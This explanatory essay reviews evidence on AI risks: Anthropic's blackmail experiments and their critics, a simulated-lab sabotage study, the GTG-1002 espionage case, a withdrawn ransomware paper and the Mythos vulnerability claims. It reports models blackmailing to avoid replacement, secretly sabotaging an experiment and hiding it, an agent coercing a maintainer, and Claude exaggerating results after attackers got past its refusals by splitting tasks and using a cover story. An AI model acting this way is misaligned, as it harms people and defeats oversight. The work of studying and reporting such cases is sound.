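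A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. In *From 8B to Frontier*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the blackmail scenario as a test and named the manipulation in all 100 runs. A commenter suggested that this could explain the low scores. This is harder to check for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, because OpenAI does not show customers their reasoning. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* offers some evidence that recognition is not enough: it told models they were in an evaluation, and the rate of harm fell only slightly. Publicity alone cannot have fixed the problem either, since Google and DeepSeek had the same year to read the code.

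### Whether the scenario is realistic

A month after the study came out, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), the best-known criticism of this kind of work. It compared research on AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers who raised chimpanzees as their own children were thrilled when one saw a swan and signed "water bird". The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had unknowingly been cueing the signs.

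Summerfield and colleagues made four complaints about the scheming literature: it relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models in mental terms that the results don't justify. They noted that not every complaint applied to every paper, and they praised the field's high standards for releasing code and data.

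The complaint about anecdotes is weak against the blackmail study, which reported rates over 100 runs. The complaint about controls is stronger, even though the study included runs without threats to the model. Those runs show that the threats cause the blackmail, but not what kind of behaviour it is. Summerfield and colleagues imagine a model that is told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between the two, yet many scheming experiments have the same structure. A model that blackmails Kyle may simply be following the goal in its instructions in the only way still available.

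The 86% rate for Claude Opus 4 without any stated goal seems to answer this only in part. According to Thomson, every version of the prompt included a line asking the model to consider its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". The version without a goal therefore still steered the model towards thinking about its own survival.

The objection to the set-up is harder to answer. Summerfield and colleagues wrote that the blackmail scenario showed models could behave unethically but revealed little about how often they would in less contrived conditions. They added that Anthropic's researchers "admit" in supplementary material that they blocked the alternatives. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the study at Anthropic, objected that this was "extremely front-and-centre" in everything the team had published. The caveats that journalists and bloggers quoted at the time support his account.

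Hubinger also classed the experiment as red-teaming, where controls matter less than they would in measuring how likely a failure is. Lynch described a more openly persuasive purpose, telling Transformer that the aim was to teach people about the risks with a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible". Both purposes are legitimate, and showing that blackmail can occur in a contrived scenario can serve either. That result cannot support an estimate of how often AI models will blackmail people in ordinary office use, and Anthropic did not offer one.

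Other researchers accepted much of the criticism but disputed how widely it applied. Sören Mindermann, who co-wrote the blackmail study, said that the complaints applied more selectively than a quick reading suggested, but he also wished that machine-learning researchers had more training in experimental design. Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research felt "lumped in", because the institute's own paper described the controls in a study he led as strong. José Orallo of Cambridge wanted researchers to establish how likely a behaviour is, what makes it more likely and what mechanism produces it. Harry Mayne of Oxford argued that scheming requires a model to act of its own accord. He wrote in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that the paper's core recommendations were hard to dispute, though some researchers privately thought it missed the point.

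Summerfield and colleagues object to the mental language in Anthropic's statement that models were "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". They compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster tells us nothing about how the actor behaves at home. Hubinger replied that the comparison supports such language, because the characters a model plays have aims, and the helpful assistant that customers deal with is one of those characters.

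Anthropic's later explanation of the blackmail partly supports both sides. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, without tools to use. The model apparently treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems do in fiction. In a related test, it misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. This is close to the institute's picture of an actor following a script, but a model that follows such a script is still a risk to a business that gives it access to email.

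Researchers have since tried more varied situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) includes one set in a fictional AI laboratory, where a model helps to run an experiment it has objected to. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11, for example by swapping in a file of zeros so that the experiment appeared to work but changed nothing. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly, but several openly blocked or altered the work without permission, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs.

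Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Google, so readers may question a test in which Gemini does worst. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they developed the scenario by testing it on certain models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They also published all 240 transcripts, so Google or anyone else can read them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues describe the UK institute's own test in a simulated laboratory, which found no confirmed case of sabotage among four leading models.

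At least one comparable incident has now occurred outside the simulations. Lynch and colleagues cite a case in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting program, rejected an autonomous agent's contribution. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. One incident doesn't show how often agents behave this way, but it makes coercion by an agent harder to dismiss as something that happens only in experiments.

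### Whether the press coverage matched

The public heard about the blackmail test before the full study came out in June, because Anthropic had described an earlier version in Claude Opus 4's system card in May 2025. The BBC's headline was *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, although the article's first sentence said that the model was only "sometimes" willing to do such things. After the June study, Harvey (2025) made a stronger claim in the title *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be*. All the models in the main results had resorted to blackmail at least once, but Anthropic's wording was "in at least some cases", and its scenario had removed the alternatives.

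Fortune's coverage was more careful. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, quoted the main caveats at length but still called DeepSeek-R1's 79% the lowest rate, when GPT-4o's was 15%. The mistake is understandable, and Anthropic is partly responsible for it, because it chose to open the study with a chart of only five models, all at 79% or above, and left the rest for a later figure.

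Transformer found that most coverage did not stress how hard the researchers had worked to produce blackmail. The blackmail study came up in Congress, and opponents of AI regulation then used the British critique to dismiss the whole field. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, called the methods flawed and "designed to grab headlines". That goes well beyond the critique, in which the institute's researchers asked for better experiments because they took the risk seriously.

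Released transcripts can correct this kind of retelling, as with a related experiment by the testing organisation Apollo Research. In a July 2025 lecture, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said the chatbot had copied itself to another server after learning it would be replaced, and concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) went back to the transcripts and pointed out that the researchers had told the chatbot to care about its goal.

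It is less clear that words such as "want" and "willing" mislead readers. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read several pages about AI. Some read articles that described the technology in human terms, and others read neutrally worded versions. The wording made little or no difference to their views on losing control of AI, on safety testing or on AI's effect on society. A separate group read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views shifted substantially. Participants read neutral explanatory articles in a single sitting, so the experiment can't rule out a slow effect from years of such language. But it suggests that journalists mislead readers of the blackmail story more by omitting that the model's alternatives were closed off than researchers do by writing that a model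 was "willing".

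## Anthropic's report on an AI-run espionage campaign

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. It described the operation in a 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and in a shorter blog post with the same title. Most of the evidence was in Anthropic's own records, and the company published almost none of it. Nor can outsiders rerun a real break-in, as anyone with a few hundred dollars can rerun the blackmail experiment.

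### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic named the group GTG-1002, short for "Generative Threat Group", its internal label for people who misuse AI. It noticed the group in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days investigating, banning accounts as it found them and alerting victims and the authorities. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions but did not name the victims.

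The attackers built a program that split each operation into small tasks and handed them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the attackers claimed to work for security firms testing clients' defences. After a person chose the target, Claude surveyed its systems, looked for weaknesses and prepared a way in. Once a person approved the break-in, Claude collected passwords, searched databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value. A person then decided which data to take.

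Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check everything. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company gave no error rate, so readers cannot tell how much of Claude's work was useful to the attackers.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, gave Congress further details on 17 December. The transcript is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Graham said that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, and that the attackers had used no fundamentally new techniques.

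### What threat reports normally contain

Security firms have long published threat reports, mainly to help other organisations find and stop the same attacker. A specialist known as djnn told The Stack, a technology news site, that readers would expect such a report to include the internet addresses the attackers used, digital fingerprints of their files, the text of their phishing emails, the names of their tools, the dates of their activity and advice for defenders. Many reports also match each step of an attack to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques kept by the American nonprofit MITRE.

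The addresses and fingerprints are indicators of compromise. If a report lists a server that attackers sent stolen files to, a hospital's security team can search its network records for connections to that server. If the team finds one from three months earlier, it may have discovered an unnoticed break-in and can start working out what the attackers took. Finding nothing is less informative, because attackers change servers often.

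Indicators also let outsiders check the report. If several unrelated organisations find a server listed in the report in their own records, on the right dates, readers no longer have to take the publisher's word that the attack happened.

Five weeks before Anthropic's report, the security firm Volexity published one about another group with suspected links to China that seemed to be using language models. Volexity included indicators that other defenders could search for. It could not see the attackers' conversations with a model, so it inferred the use of AI from their pace, the variety of their campaigns and some nonsensical decisions. It warned that no single piece of evidence could settle the question. Anthropic could see what the attackers asked Claude to do, but it gave other defenders much less to search for.

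### The missing indicators

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher who had also criticised a paper from MIT Sloan and Safe Security on AI and ransomware, complained that Anthropic's report contained no indicators and nothing defenders could act on. He added that the attackers' techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing products could detect them. He was right about the indicators. The report gives no server addresses or file fingerprints, and it does not name the attackers' hacking tools.

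In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, responded that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had sharing agreements, but had not wanted to make them public. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers.

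Klein does not explain the decision in published remarks, but there are defensible reasons for it. If a company publishes a list of servers, the attackers know which ones to abandon. The list may also reveal how the company detects misuse, or help outsiders identify a victim. Private sharing avoids some of these problems and still protects the partners, but it does little for a chemical manufacturer that has no agreement with Anthropic, and it gives independent researchers nothing to check.

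Indicators might have been less useful here than usual. The attackers relied mostly on free tools that legitimate security testers also use, so the tools' fingerprints would have raised many false alarms. Rob T. Lee argued in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* that the early stages took place inside Anthropic's systems, where the targets' security teams could not see them. That is true of the planning, but Claude also scanned the targets' networks, which should have left traces there. Other organisations would have known what to look for if they had a list of the servers the attackers scanned from.

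### The 80% to 90% figure

Anthropic has described the 80% to 90% figure in several ways. The full report says Claude did that share of the "tactical work", and the blog post says it did that share of "the campaign". Graham's written testimony gave the figure as a share of the campaign's tasks, and his spoken testimony gave it as a share of the work that had previously required people. These are different quantities, and Anthropic did not publish a calculation for any of them.

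The report's figure of 10% to 20% for people's share of the effort is probably not a share of working time. In its example of a break-in, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In its example of a data theft, Claude works for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. At the midpoints of those ranges, people account for only about 5% of the time. If the figure is a share of tasks, it depends on how finely Anthropic divided the work.

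It also seems to leave out the preparation. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the program that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the operation. Klein estimated that the attacks would otherwise have needed a team of about ten, but said that a human operator was still necessary and that the system was "not fully automatic". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) used the phrase "partially autonomous" in its headline, whereas Anthropic's blog post had described an attack "executed without substantial human intervention".

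According to the report, the estimate came from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests to Claude. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its blog post, which had said that Claude made thousands of requests per second. The post now says that Claude made thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". That is still too fast for a person typing, so it is good evidence that software was sending the requests. It does not show how many of the decisions Claude made, or how many of those decisions were good.

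Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done just as well. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and examples of failure. Anthropic could probably have released a few of these with the victims' details removed.

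Other critics doubted that Claude could have done so much. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. This objection is weaker than Easterly's, because the attackers had worked hard on their software, gave Claude small tasks and checked its answers, and still failed in most of their attempts. Researchers at New York University had also already built a similar system that automated large parts of a ransomware attack.

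Several specialists found the account believable. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought tools like Claude clearly gave attackers more speed and scale, but wondered whether that made up for the tools' limitations. Royal Hansen, a Google security executive who testified alongside Graham, treated the attack as real and noted that it mostly used commodity tools. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, called it the first confirmed case of AI agents carrying out most of an attack. But Lee relied on Anthropic's account and got parts of it wrong. A month after the correction, Lee's article still gave the request rate as thousands per second. It also described the targets as American, although Graham's written testimony referred to foreign governments and global companies.

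The critics are therefore right that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the figure. It is also too poorly defined to compare with figures for other attacks. The broader claim, that Claude did much of the hands-on work under human direction, is plausible and fits what Anthropic disclosed about the operation's failures.

### Who was behind it

The report calls GTG-1002 a Chinese state-sponsored group without explaining how Anthropic reached that conclusion, and the blog post adds only that the company has "high confidence". Anthropic staff gave their reasons later. Klein said the group's servers and behaviour resembled those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The operators generally worked from nine to six, took weekends off and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Graham added that their lunch breaks matched the Chinese working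 day.

The working hours are weak evidence, because other countries share China's time zone and a careful attacker could imitate a Chinese schedule. The overlap with servers used in earlier attacks could be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published it. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose.

Some specialists found the choice of Claude odd. Saade pointed out that a Chinese state group could use private models without exposing its activity to an American company, and speculated that the attackers might have wanted publicity. They may instead have wanted the best programming tool available and expected their disguises to work.

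### Commercial interest

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that security specialist Daniel Card dismissed the announcement as a marketing stunt. The Stack also noted that in 2024 Anthropic's head of security had to back away from a claim about Claude's ability to find software flaws, after a researcher showed that the model had apparently invented one.

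Anthropic did have something to gain. The report recommends that security teams use AI for defence, presents Claude as a product that can help, and says Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively. In testimony, Graham used the case to argue for keeping advanced chips from China, which would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta was known for releasing open-weight models.

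But the report also embarrassed Anthropic, because it showed that attackers had fooled Claude with a simple cover story and used it to break into several organisations. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why the company had taken two weeks to notice. A company that cared only about its image could have banned the accounts and kept quiet. Anthropic's commercial motive is a good reason to ask for more evidence, particularly for its claim that the campaign was a "first", but it doesn't show that the company made anything up.

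### Later evidence

No victim, government agency or other security firm appears to have published its own evidence of the GTG-1002 campaign. MITRE has added the campaign to the ATT&CK catalogue, where it looks like an established case, but the entry closely follows Anthropic's wording and cites the same reference for every technique. The testimony about the attack at the congressional hearing also came from Anthropic, though it is on the public record and knowingly misleading Congress is a crime.

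Anthropic returned to the subject in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a much longer report published that September. The company briefly mentions the 2025 operation as a "suspected state-sponsored campaign" and says that attackers of every kind it investigated have since adopted the same way of working. "Suspected" sounds less certain than the earlier "high confidence", although Anthropic may not have intended a change. The report's discussion of cyberattacks offers no new evidence about GTG-1002.

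Anthropic does disclose much more about other attackers. For several cases, it lists indicators such as server addresses, web domains and chat group identifiers. It names the malware used by a Russian espionage group and says that two members of a Chinese-speaking group were computing undergraduates in Hunan. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, noted that similar reporting by OpenAI lacked such indicators, but that Anthropic still gave no overall figures for misuse. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so readers can't use them to estimate how common such attacks are.

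These disclosures show that Anthropic can publish indicators without giving up its investigations, though it may have had particular reasons not to publish them in 2025. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google and founded Meta's threat-disruption team, warned that companies would stop reporting misuse unless somebody rewarded or required it.

The newer cases also make the 2025 account more believable. In one, a lone French-speaking activist used Claude against 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. Most of this evidence again comes from Anthropic, but the Russian case has some outside support. Two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft published its own investigation of the same group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi, which redirected guests to servers that delivered malware. Microsoft's findings support Anthropic's account of the hotel attacks, but not of what Claude contributed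 to them.

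## The withdrawn MIT Sloan and Safe Security paper on ransomware

In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported that groups using AI had carried out 80.83% of some 2,800 recorded attacks with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the paper's four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and the other two at Safe Security, a company that sells AI software for measuring cyber risk. The paper's sources were public, unlike the records behind Anthropic's espionage report, but they did not support its claim. The figure circulated for six months before security specialists objected and MIT took the paper down.

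### How an attack came to count as AI-driven

The paper describes no test for whether AI played a part in any particular attack. The authors named eight ransomware groups as "AI-enabled", added up the attacks recorded under each group's name, and got 2,272, which is 80.83% of 2,811. They did not define "AI-enabled" or release the list of attacks.

Suppose there are 100 ransomware attacks in a year, of which a gang called Heron carries out 60, a gang called Stoat 25 and others 15. AI is used in only one of them, when a member of Heron asks a chatbot to correct the English in the ransom note, so it plays a part in 1% of the attacks. But if this method counts Heron as a group that uses AI, all 60 of its attacks become AI attacks and the share is 60%. If a website then predicts that Stoat will start using AI next year, and someone adds Stoat to the list of groups that use AI, the share rises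 to 85%.

Counting by group is especially misleading for ransomware because many large groups rent their software to other criminals, who choose the victims and break in themselves. If one of these customers uses a chatbot, that isn't evidence that the others do.

The total of 2,811 is also wrong, or at least mislabelled. The authors present it as all the attacks recorded in 2023 and 2024. But a later table lists ten "AI-associated" groups, and their attacks in 2024 alone add up to exactly 2,811:

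| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Source cited in the count |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Play | 340 | Left out of the count |
| Akira | 314 | Article predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Medusa | 199 | Left out of the count |
| BlackBasta | 189 | US government advisory |
| ALPHV | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security firm's post on stopping an attack |
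| DragonForce | 84 | Security firm's page on one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Security firm's report on the group's alleged use of AI |

The 80.83% therefore appears to be the share of these ten groups' attacks that remains after leaving out Play and Medusa. Attacks by groups outside the ten could not have lowered it. Since the paper describes all ten groups as AI-associated, its reasoning should have given 100%.

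The four groups with advisories from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, or three quarters. None of the advisories mentions AI, according to Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*. Judging by their titles, only one of the other sources, on FunkSec, is about a group already using AI. FunkSec carried out 2.6% of the attacks, and some of those may not have used AI.

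The paper also treats ordinary criminal habits as signs of AI, such as skipping unimportant files, asking richer victims for more money and striking at weekends. It calls WannaCry and NotPetya, two programs that spread themselves around the world in 2017, "AI-powered". It says only that two other malware families have "AI-like features".

### How the figure spread

The paper's summary makes a stronger claim than its data section. The data section attributes 80.83% of attacks to groups "utilizing AI", but the summary states that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks", and the subtitle makes much the same claim. Journalists who later wrote that AI powered the attacks were following the paper's own summary.

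MIT Sloan's cybersecurity centre, CAMS, promoted the figure first. Its co-director Stuart Madnick repeated it at a members-only conference in May, according to CAMS's summary of the event, *AI and Cybersecurity*. Vidit Baxi, a Safe Security co-founder who co-wrote the paper, spoke there on a panel moderated by Michael Siegel, the lead author. CAMS then told readers in *Newsletter #59* (2025) that researchers "were able to determine" that AI powered 80% of ransomware attacks.

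An article by Zach Church on MIT Sloan's website brought the figure to a wider audience. Its original title was "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. The trade press had picked up the story by 11 September. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and rested on comprehensive data. Sivesind also copied one of the paper's errors, which credits ALPHV with the 189 attacks that another table attributes to BlackBasta. The security firm Red Sky Alliance published nearly the same text in *AI & Ransomware Together*.

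Some articles about the paper introduced new errors. Çelebi (2025), in *MIT Sloan*, wrote that the other 20% of attacks did not involve AI, and TechRadar's headline, *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, made the same mistake. If the total came from the table of ten groups, the other 20% were attacks by Play and Medusa, two groups the paper also associates with AI. *The era of AI ransomware is bad news for everyone* said researchers had found evidence of deepfakes, cloned voices and AI-assisted password cracking in the 2,800 attacks. The paper listed these as things criminals can do with AI, but did not report finding them in those attacks.

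Some versions also left out Safe Security's name. Mugglehead credited the figure to a report by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and *The AI Paradox* (2025), a post by the cloud computing company Expedient, credited "a recent MIT Sloan analysis". A reader who saw the figure in several places could easily have thought that several people had checked it, when every version relied on the same document.

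### What MIT's name added

Safe Security sells AI products for managing cyber risk, and the paper urges organisations to use AI for that purpose. If the company had published the figure without MIT, readers would have had an obvious reason for caution, but MIT's name made it look like academic research. The paper was a working paper, released before peer review, but few retellings explained this.

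CAMS is a consortium that companies pay to join, and Gooding argued that this can bring its research closer to its members' interests. She criticised the lack of openness about funding and review, though she did not think the arrangement unethical in itself. The title page names Safe Security as the employer of two authors, but the paper has no statement about funding or conflicts of interest. One of the sources for its advice is a Safe Security blog post promoting the company's approach.

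Techzine reported that two MIT professors sat on Safe Security's board and that the company was funding the collaboration. Kevin Beaumont, who led the criticism, said they were on a technical advisory board. That is a weaker connection, since advisers don't normally run a company. But they may have a financial stake in it, so the paper's readers should have been told about the role. *MIT releases, then quietly removes, nonsense AI cybersecurity paper*, a repost from the blog Pivot to AI, adds that Safe Security advertised its AI product as developed with MIT and cited the paper as evidence of the problem the product was meant to solve.

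None of this proves that anyone adjusted the figure to help the company. The MIT researchers may have trusted a partner's data. Either way, readers could take MIT's name as a sign that someone had checked the vendor's claim, which apparently never happened.

### Why practitioners noticed first

In late October 2025 Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" on Mastodon. He said it claimed without evidence that almost every major ransomware group used AI. He said that he monitored many of these groups himself and that the claim was untrue. He also pointed out that CISA had never said that REvil, one of the groups the paper discusses, used AI to set its ransom demands.

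Marcus Hutchins, who became famous for stopping the WannaCry outbreak, made similar objections on LinkedIn. He said the authors seemed to count a group if it used AI "for anything in any capacity" and never explained how they knew that it did. He had tracked many of the groups in his job and said they did not use AI. He also said several had disbanded before 2023, one of them before the first GPT model existed. This last point does more damage to the authors' credibility than to their arithmetic, because the defunct groups, such as Emotet and Maze, appear in their examples but not among the eight groups they counted.

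Beaumont and Hutchins saw the problem quickly because they knew the ransomware groups. Anyone who doubted them could search the CISA advisories for "AI", without access to Safe Security's data. As far as the published record shows, the paper had no formal review that might have caught the error earlier. A good referee would surely have asked for a definition of "AI-enabled", but one who specialised in management might not have known that the police had dismantled Emotet years before.

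Still, the paper had been online for more than six months. Specialists had little reason to read it until the September coverage made the figure hard to avoid, and by then the figure had reached the managers who decide what companies spend on security.

The critics showed that the paper lacked good evidence for its 80% figure, but not that the true share was close to zero. Beaumont went further, writing that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing". But people who investigate a break-in usually see what happened on the victim's network, not what the criminals asked a chatbot beforehand, so they could easily miss that AI wrote a phishing email. Their experience is better evidence against the paper's more dramatic claim, that AI was already running whole attacks with little human help.

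Other research from the time also contradicts that claim. Gooding cites a 2025 report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which found that criminals were using AI for phishing, voice cloning and gathering information. The only malware ENISA knew of that used AI while running came from researchers' demonstrations. Verizon's annual data breach study found that ransomware attackers still got in mainly through stolen passwords and unpatched software. MIT CAMS's own *Newsletter #61* (2025) describes a prize-winning study by Madnick and Angelica Marotta that drew on just over 70 documented AI-related cyber incidents of all kinds from 2023 to 2025. They were not trying to count every case, but their total is far smaller than 2,272 ransomware attacks in a single year.

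### The withdrawal

By 31 October MIT had removed the paper and put up a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel said the authors were working as fast as possible on a new version, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. He said the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it" and that companies could prepare. The second point is hard to reconcile with the paper, which had given a measurement to two decimal places.

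MIT Sloan also rewrote its web article. The new version, *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense* (Church), keeps the advice and many of the quotations but drops the 80% figure. An editor's note says that MIT removed references to a working paper "that is being updated following recent reviews". The note does not mention that the figure had been in the headline or that critics had challenged it, so a reader who remembered the figure would not learn that it was unsupported.

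No revised paper seems to have appeared. In May 2026 the editor's note still said the update was under way. CAMS's newsletter for the last quarter of 2025 lists awards, talks and press interviews but doesn't mention the paper or its withdrawal.

TechRadar did no better at correcting its coverage. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* pointed out that the same TechRadar journalist wrote both the original story and the one about the withdrawal. In the second story, the journalist wrote that "several outlets" had cited the paper but did not say that TechRadar was one of them, and the first story carried no correction.

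### Surveys and newer statistics

Many vendor statistics come from opinion surveys, which avoid the paper's counting problem. Gooding describes a 2025 survey of 1,100 security leaders, sponsored by the security firm CrowdStrike, in which 38% of chief security officers named AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. As the threat analyst Harlan Carvey commented, such surveys measure perception. Beaumont blamed the security chiefs as well as the vendors, because around a thousand chiefs had answered the questions.

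Surveying victims is an improvement, but its value depends on what they are asked. *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) leads with victims' judgments about whether AI helped their attackers, which they often cannot know because a polished email or a fast attack may not involve AI. *Ransomware Attacks Move Beyond Enterprise Systems to Theaten Employees' Families* (THE Journal, 2026) covers a survey of victims by the security firm Semperis, which reported that attackers were putting pressure on employees and their families, something victims are well placed to know.

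In October 2026, CBS News reported a figure similar to the withdrawn one under the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. AI has improved a lot since 2024, so a high share is more plausible now. But "linked to" could describe an attack that AI ran from start to finish or one by a gang whose members sometimes use a chatbot, and the number means little until readers know which.

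Detailed investigations of single attacks provide better evidence, even when a vendor publishes them. In November 2026 the security firm Bitdefender described a ransomware attack on European schools in which a person did some of the work and an AI agent did the rest. Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, called it the first such case the firm had investigated. Baciu thanked a colleague, Martin Zugec, who had complained during the 2025 dispute about the industry's "obsession with fictional threats". The attack shows that AI agents now take part in real ransomware operations, which Beaumont had dismissed outright a year earlier. But if AI had been automating most ransomware attacks in 2024, a large security firm would probably have investigated one before 2026.

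## Security flaws announced before outsiders could check them

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. Readers could look up the sources cited for the MIT ransomware figure, but almost nobody could check Anthropic's claim, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and publishing the details would have helped criminals exploit them. Evidence released over the following months supported some parts of the claim better than others.

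### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before other developers produced similar models. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) presented the technical evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put each program they tested on an isolated computer and asked copies of the model to look for a security flaw, each starting from a different file. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. The researchers said the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and could also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to carry out an attack.

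Readers could check a few examples immediately because the flaws were already public. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let attackers crash machines remotely. It found that flaw and several dozen others in about a thousand runs, for a total of under $20,000. In FreeBSD, another operating system, it found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gave attackers complete control of certain file servers. The researchers also described a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, but did not consider it critical.

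These examples showed that the model could find flaws that experts had missed for decades, but they could not show that there were thousands more. Soon after the announcement, VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, searched the public catalogue of known flaws. It found 40 entries credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of which explicitly mentioned Glasswing.

### How coordinated disclosure works

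Security researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maintainers about a new flaw privately and publish the details after a fix or a deadline. In Anthropic's version, Claude first identifies a possible flaw. An outside security firm tries to reproduce it, rates its severity as low, medium, high or critical, and writes a report. The maintainers, often volunteers, receive the report privately and write a patch. Anthropic publishes the details once users have had time to install the patch. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

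Without a deadline, maintainers might ignore a report until somebody else finds and exploits the same flaw. In April Anthropic promised to publish no later than 135 days after reporting a flaw. For reports sent from January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the normal limit to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest. If maintainers don't reply within 15 days, the company will aim to bring in an outside coordinator.

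This process protects users, but outsiders may have to wait months for the evidence behind a claim. In the meantime, the finder can still announce how many flaws it has found, as Anthropic did.

### What a hash commitment proves

Anthropic tried to make up for the secrecy with hash commitments. A hash function turns any document into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work out an unknown document from its code, or find two documents with the same code.

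Suppose a researcher discovers on 1 March that a hospital's booking system accepts a blank password. The researcher writes a description of the flaw, runs it through a hash function and posts the resulting code online, which attackers can't use to work out the flaw. In June, after the supplier has fixed the system, the researcher publishes the description. Anyone can then run it through the same function. If the result matches the code from March, the researcher must have had exactly that description on 1 March, because changing even a comma would have produced a different code.

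A commitment therefore proves that someone had a document by a certain date, but not that the document is correct. If the researcher had made a mistake and the system actually rejected blank passwords, the codes would still match. They also would not show how serious the flaw was, or whether a person or an AI model had found it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that their files "could be empty". They published 15 commitments in April, too few to establish thousands of flaws even if every document had been available.

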